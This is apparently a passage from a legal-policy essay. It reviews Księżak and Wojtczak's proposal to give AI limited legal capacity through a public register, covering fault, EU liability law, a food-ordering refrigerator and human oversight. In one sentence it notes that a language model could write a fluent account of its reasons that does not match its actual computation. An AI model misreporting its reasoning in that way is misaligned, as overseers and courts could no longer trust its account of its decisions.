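Their test for AI avoids the problem by comparing its conduct with its entry in the register. A court would start from two presumptions, either of which evidence could overturn:

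- **The AI performs its declared function and no other.** If it turns out to have pursued a different function, the court would treat it as having acted intentionally. The claimant could rely on confirmation from its author, proof of hacking or circumstances that made the deviation sufficiently probable.
- **The AI can perform that function as effectively as declared.** If it performed badly, the court would treat it as negligent, unless the cause was something that neither the AI nor its author could influence, such as the available data, or the injured person was responsible.

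An AI could be at fault in this sense even if someone prevented the damage. A customer might then be able to end a contract because of lost trust.

Calling the first kind of failure intentional is hard to justify. Under the European model rules that Księżak and Wojtczak quote, people cause damage intentionally if they mean to cause it, or if they mean to do something knowing that the damage will almost certainly follow. A hacked delivery robot does neither. The intention is the hacker's, and Księżak and Wojtczak say elsewhere in the chapter that the hacker would be liable.

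Negligence fits an AI better, because civil law already judges it by an external standard of conduct. But an AI that performs worse than its makers declared looks very much like a defective product. The practical question is then whether the AI's own fund or its manufacturer should pay.

Even after a finding of fault, the victim would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody can explain how the system works. In a 2021 article, Wojtczak and Księżak suggested putting this question to a jury of sworn experts, who would discuss it together instead of giving competing opinions to a judge.

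### What EU law does now

EU law makes manufacturers pay for damage their defective products cause. The EU adopted its new Product Liability Directive in October 2024 (Maastricht University, *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*), and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, can presume the defect or the link. When the Commission proposed these disclosure rules and presumptions in 2022, Księżak and Wojtczak thought that their many conditions and exceptions might make cases longer and more complicated.

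The companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have given similar help to people who had to prove fault. A court could have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the damage where this was reasonably likely. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that on 11 February 2025 the Commission revealed it was likely to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Poland, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, had been interested in continuing the work, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

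Fault-based claims are therefore governed by the tort law of each member state, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. The Commission had also postponed the question of compulsory insurance to a second stage of the same reform. By withdrawing the reform, it removed the planned route to this insurance, one of the safeguards on which Księżak and Wojtczak rely.

The new Product Liability Directive would not cover the collision between delivery robots, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A company whose robot was destroyed would have to rely on a contract or on national tort law. Where national law requires fault, the company would have to show that some person or business had been careless, and perhaps nobody was careless if the other owner had chosen a certified robot and maintained it properly. The company would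 have someone to sue if the AI had its own fund and its own standard of care. Making the other robot's owner strictly liable would also achieve this and is simpler, but Księżak and Wojtczak consider that kind of rule unjustified when both parties use the same technology.

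## What a registered AI could and could not do

In Księżak and Wojtczak's scheme, an AI's register entry sets both its standard of care and which contracts it can make. A juridical act, such as a contract, depends on intention, so they explain how a program without consciousness could have anything like a will in "Will and Discernment", the third chapter of their 2023 book.

### A record in place of consciousness

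On their account, someone acts from free will if they have more than one option, choose between the options for a reason, and are conscious of doing so. They think the most advanced AI already meets the first two requirements. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found strategies that human players didn't know.

Księżak and Wojtczak treat consciousness mainly as a source of evidence about whether a decision was free. People can't observe their own neurons, so they know whether they acted freely only from experience, and others have to rely on what they say. A program can keep a record of its data, its options and its reasons for choosing one of them. Księżak and Wojtczak argue that, for legal purposes, it doesn't matter whether the AI knows its decision was free, as long as people can check whether it was.

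This argument is stronger about evidence than about will. A person who buys milk understands that they will owe money for it, but a log showing that a program selected milk doesn't show that the program understands this. Księżak and Wojtczak would interpret concepts like will and knowledge in light of the AI's registered purpose. A program registered to buy food would then intend its food purchases only in a legal sense, which may be all that contract law needs.

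They call their substitute for free will the "unhindered competence of deciding", or UCD. An AI has it only if it meets ten conditions together:

- Registration and explanation: (1) the AI has a legal registration or certificate covering its aim and its way of reasoning, and (2) it and its actions are fully explainable.
- Independence: (3) it learns without supervision or has finished its supervised learning, and (4) no human or other AI may influence how it gathers data or chooses.
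- Information: (5) it gathers the data for the best possible choice unsupervised, from the best sources available in the circumstances, and (6) it has adequate ways of checking and evaluating them.
- Choice: (7) it finds at least two options, (8) chooses one because of its registered aim, (9) acts on that choice, and (10) can justify what it did by its aim, its data and its registered way of reasoning.

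Few human shoppers would pass this test, yet people make valid contracts every day on poor information, under the influence of advertising, and for reasons they soon forget.

### How the register would work

Księżak and Wojtczak describe the register in their fourth chapter, "Capacity for Juridical Acts". It would cover every AI system in use, preferably worldwide but more realistically across a region such as the EU. They would include even harmless-looking systems because they think nobody can separate the risks of a single system from those of AI as a whole. The registered systems would range from those with no capacity for juridical acts to those with broad capacity.

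An AI would gain its capacity when it was registered, and only for the purpose stated in its entry. The register would be public. In any transaction the AI would identify itself with a symbol, which the other party could use to look up what the AI may do, whether its certificate is valid and who is liable for the AI.

Księżak and Wojtczak model the legal effect of an entry on the land and mortgage register. The law would presume that an AI registered for a type of contract is able to conclude it. The contract would be void if someone proved that the AI lacked UCD at the time, for instance because of a serious system error, incorrect data or hacking. Anything the AI did outside its registered purpose would be void automatically. An AI that acted outside its purpose or without registration would also be illegal, and they say it should be "eliminated physically".

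The law is much more lenient with companies. If a company registered to trade in exotic wood buys something else, the contract usually stands, although the directors may have to answer to the company's members. English courts used to hold such contracts void, but lawmakers later largely abandoned the rule because it hurt outsiders who had dealt with the company in good faith. Księżak and Wojtczak would revive the rule for AI. They also reject the idea that AI should be allowed to do whatever the law does not forbid.

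### Three purchases by a refrigerator

Księżak and Wojtczak's main example is a refrigerator that learns what its owner eats, reads sensors in the home and on the owner's body, and decides what food to order and from whom. It acts as the owner's agent. They argue that an agent needs only the ability to conclude the contract, because the rights and debts go to the person it represents. They suggest that the register might also let the refrigerator own "only money to a certain amount and only for buying food".

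While the owner is asleep, the refrigerator stays within its limit and spends €40 on vegetables and a French cheese he has never heard of. The contract is valid and binds him, although the refrigerator made the decision. He did not have to consent to this particular cheese, because he authorised the refrigerator to buy food when he switched it on.

The refrigerator then spends €250 on a coffee machine. It has enough money, but a coffee machine is not food, so the purchase is void. The owner owes nothing, and the seller has to return the €250 and try to get the machine back.

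The result would be different if the refrigerator had stayed within its registered purpose but exceeded its owner's instructions. Suppose its entry covered all household purchases and the owner had told it to buy only food. It would then be like a human agent who acts without authority, and the owner could approve the purchase afterwards and keep the machine. In a more extreme example from Księżak and Wojtczak, the owner says "buy meat and dairy" and the refrigerator buys a yoghurt factory. If the owner refused to approve that contract, the seller could claim compensation from the AI's own assets, an insurer, or the user or producer.

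**Food during a coma.** The owner is in a coma after a road accident, and the refrigerator orders another €40 of food. This contract is also valid. The owner had capacity when he gave the refrigerator its authority, and Księżak and Wojtczak would let that authority continue until a court or other competent body found a lasting loss of capacity and cancelled it. They expect the refrigerator to stop ordering when its sensors detect that nobody is eating. The refrigerator's authority would normally end if the owner died.

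Księżak and Wojtczak apply the same reasoning to an online business whose owner falls into a coma while an AI continues to trade. This case is harder because a trading program may have no sensors on its owner and could lose a lot of money before anyone went to court. They rely on technical standards and human oversight to prevent such losses. A simple addition would be an automatic cut-off if the owner failed to confirm the AI's authority every few weeks.

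If a young child switched the refrigerator on, it would have no valid authority, and its purchases would not normally bind the child. Księżak and Wojtczak consider whether the rules for people who help others without being asked could apply to a beneficial purchase. They doubt it, partly because the child started the process and the AI might be unable to identify which adult to inform.

### Ownership, authorship and the excluded rights

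The limit on the refrigerator's money is one of several that Księżak and Wojtczak propose in their chapter on property. Lawmakers could forbid an AI to own land, to buy from private individuals or the state, to bid at a bailiff's auction, or to hold property above a certain value. They could also require an AI to report its acquisitions or sell some of them. The aim is to stop AI systems from using their speed and access to data to gain control of the economy, or from saving enough to buy their freedom. An AI's property would not have the constitutional protection that human property has.

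The refrigerator would own money while being someone's property. Księżak and Wojtczak see no contradiction, since the same thing can be an owner in one legal relationship and property in another. Shareholders own a company in a loose sense, and the company owns its buildings. But the arrangement may be unnecessary. In Roman law a slave could trade with a fund called the *peculium*, which legally belonged to the master, and creditors could sue the master up to its value. Księżak and Wojtczak reject the comparison with slaves because slaves were humans with natural abilities. That is a good reason to avoid the metaphor, but a modern lawmaker could still use a similar fund, setting aside €300 of the owner's money for the refrigerator's debts.

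In their chapter on copyright, Księżak and Wojtczak argue that an AI can be the author of a work. Copyright protects works that are new and individual, and they think AI already produces music, poems and pictures of this kind. The AI would have the right to be named as author, which would prevent its user from claiming the work. Its owner could enforce this right on its behalf. The AI would not necessarily have any right to the income from the work.

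They are more concerned that programs that produce works continuously could drive human artists out of the market. They suggest three remedies: a general tax on the use of AI, a levy that compensates existing artists, or a foundation that would own the economic rights in AI works and pay for new works by humans. None of these requires the AI to be an author. A right of authorship that mainly increases the owner's licence fees also works much like a trade mark, and a law requiring accurate labels on AI works would prevent most false claims.

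Księżak and Wojtczak rule out any right for an AI to exist, to keep its code or robot body intact, or to copy itself. It could not change its own code, and only people could decide whether to make copies. If somebody damaged the code, any claim would be for the economic loss. They argue that people need to stay in control and that an AI that feels nothing has no experiences to protect. If an AI became conscious, only the need for control would still apply. They also say that AI should never have freedom.

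### Whether anyone can fully explain a decision

Condition 2 of UCD requires an AI to be "fully" explainable, but in the next chapter Księżak and Wojtczak doubt that this is possible. There they require only a "proper degree" of explainability and make the whole proposal conditional on it. They quote the computer scientists Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer, who observed that it is much easier to train a neural network than to understand why it gives a particular output. Other obstacles are that an explanation can reveal trade secrets or personal data, an explainable system may perform worse, and accident investigators and customers need different explanations.

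The difference between the two wordings matters because of the presumption. If a contract is void when someone proves the AI lacked UCD, and UCD requires full explainability, then anyone who regretted a contract could attack it by showing that some part of the system was opaque. This would be easy to show for most systems built on large neural networks.

The weaker requirement is more promising, and Księżak and Wojtczak draw a distinction that helps in applying it. A trace identifies the steps a program executed, an explanation reports how it reached the decision, and a justification gives reasons why the decision was correct. A grocery purchase needs little more than a reliable trace. If the refrigerator records the stock it detected, the offers it received, the price limit and its software version, a court can usually tell whether it stayed within its purpose and whether anyone had tampered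 with it, without knowing why the network selected one cheese over another. An AI's own explanation should count for less than a log it cannot edit, because a language model could write a fluent account of its reasons that did not match the computation behind its choice.

Rashkovski, in *Is There Legal Readiness for Artificial Intelligence to Be Recognized*, similarly proposes limited legal subjectivity and asks for roughly this kind of evidence: decision logs, retained data, technical documentation and the possibility of an independent audit. Rashkovski would register only high-risk autonomous systems, each with its own identifier, and start with trials in fields such as algorithmic trading.

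### Outside influence and human oversight

Taken literally, condition 4 would deprive almost every useful AI of UCD. A seller who offers the refrigerator a discount influences its choice, and so does an owner who tells it not to buy cake. The condition makes sense only if "influence" means interference with how the system works, such as hacking or a secret instruction from the manufacturer to favour one shop.

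It also fits badly with human oversight, which Księżak and Wojtczak support. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which they discuss at length, required that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop it. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that this year's amendments postponed the duty of human oversight for eight categories of high-risk system but did not change it. If the mere possibility of intervention counts as influence, the systems that comply most fully with the AI Act would be the least able to make contracts.

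The two requirements are compatible if the law distinguishes blocking a decision from changing it. An owner who cancels the refrigerator's order before it goes out prevents a contract without calling the AI's competence into question. If he edits the order instead, he has made the decision himself, so the contract should count as his. Once the seller has accepted, the stop button should affect only future orders, since otherwise the owner could use it to escape a bad bargain. Rashkovski goes further and makes the AI's legal status conditional on human oversight, including an emergency switch where the risk requires it.

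Software updates cause a similar difficulty. A manufacturer may change the AI model in a refrigerator several times a year, and each change could alter the registered way of reasoning. Officials could handle both updates and general-purpose assistants by registering each product or deployment instead of the underlying model. Each entry would have a narrow purpose, and every machine that holds money would have a separate identifier. This would keep the registered purpose but require an enormous number of entries.

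### Who bears the loss when an act is void

The rule on void acts would probably hurt the seller of the coffee machine, who has to refund the money and may get back a used machine. Księżak and Wojtczak would answer that he could have checked the register. That is reasonable for a business whose software does this automatically, but less convincing for a private person selling a second-hand machine online. Księżak and Wojtczak also leave the person who put the AI on the market or into service legally responsible, so the seller might recover his losses from that person, but he would have to bring a claim.

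Hacking is a more serious problem, because the register would not reveal it. Suppose a hacker makes the refrigerator order €200 of steak. The grocer checks the register entry, which permits food purchases, and delivers the steak. The owner later proves the hack. Under the paper's rule the contract is void, although the register is also meant to protect people who rely on it. In land law, such protection typically lets an honest buyer keep the property even if the register was wrong. The same solution would work here. The grocer's contract would stand, and the owner or an insurer would recover the money from the hacker or from a manufacturer whose security was poor. The owner is usually in a better position than the grocer to carry the risk, because he chose to use the machine and can insure it.

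The rule could also reward owners who never register their AI. An owner could wait to see how a purchase turned out, and only reveal that it was void if it went badly. In their fourth chapter, Księżak and Wojtczak reject treating an unregistered AI as its user's tool, because they think it would make transactions less certain. In the fifth, they accept this as one possible rule where the user knew of the AI's action and consented. The later view is better and should be the normal rule.

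### The EU database as it now stands

The AI Act already provides for a public database of high-risk systems. The 2021 proposal required providers to describe each system's intended purpose there. Księżak and Wojtczak noted that if the registered purpose also determined which contracts a system could make, the result would be the same as with their own idea.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, has since amended the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Some systems in the listed areas are exempt from the high-risk rules because they pose little risk. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that their providers must still register them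 but will have to supply less information.

This database is still far from the register Księżak and Wojtczak want. A refrigerator that buys groceries would not appear in it, because it falls outside the listed areas. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. Most importantly, the database exists for supervision. A provider who breaks the rules may have to pay a fine or withdraw the product. But an entry does not give the AI the power to make contracts, and a missing entry does not make a contract void under the Act.

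### Binding the user without a new legal subject

Other rules deal with automated contracts directly. Under the 2005 UN convention on electronic communications in international contracts, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed each step that an automated system took. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states can adopt into their own law. It attributes a system's action in the way the parties have agreed or, if they have no agreement, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional provision, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user could not have expected it.

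These rules handle the refrigerator's first two purchases without making it a legal subject. The owner is bound by the €40 grocery order. He is probably also bound by the coffee machine purchase, since an ordinary seller would have no reason to suspect a mistake. He could escape the yoghurt factory purchase if the seller should have realised that no household would order one. National law on capacity and agency governs the coma case, and would also have to settle it under Księżak and Wojtczak's scheme.

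Księżak and Wojtczak object to treating an autonomous AI as a tool because it does more than transmit its user's will. They raise the same objection about high-frequency trading, where lawyers speak as if a human had concluded each trade on the AI's advice, although no human could follow the trades at that speed. The objection works against a theory that treats the user as having made the decision, but it has much less force against a rule of attribution, which only determines who is bound. Employers are already legally bound by contracts that their staff negotiate without them.

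Attributing an AI's acts to its owner gives a seller no way to look up what a stranger's AI may buy, and gives the owner no public limit to point to when the AI exceeds its task. A register could provide both by publishing the limits of the authority the owner has given the AI, as some countries' commercial registers do for company representatives. The AI would not have to own anything or be a legal subject for this to work.
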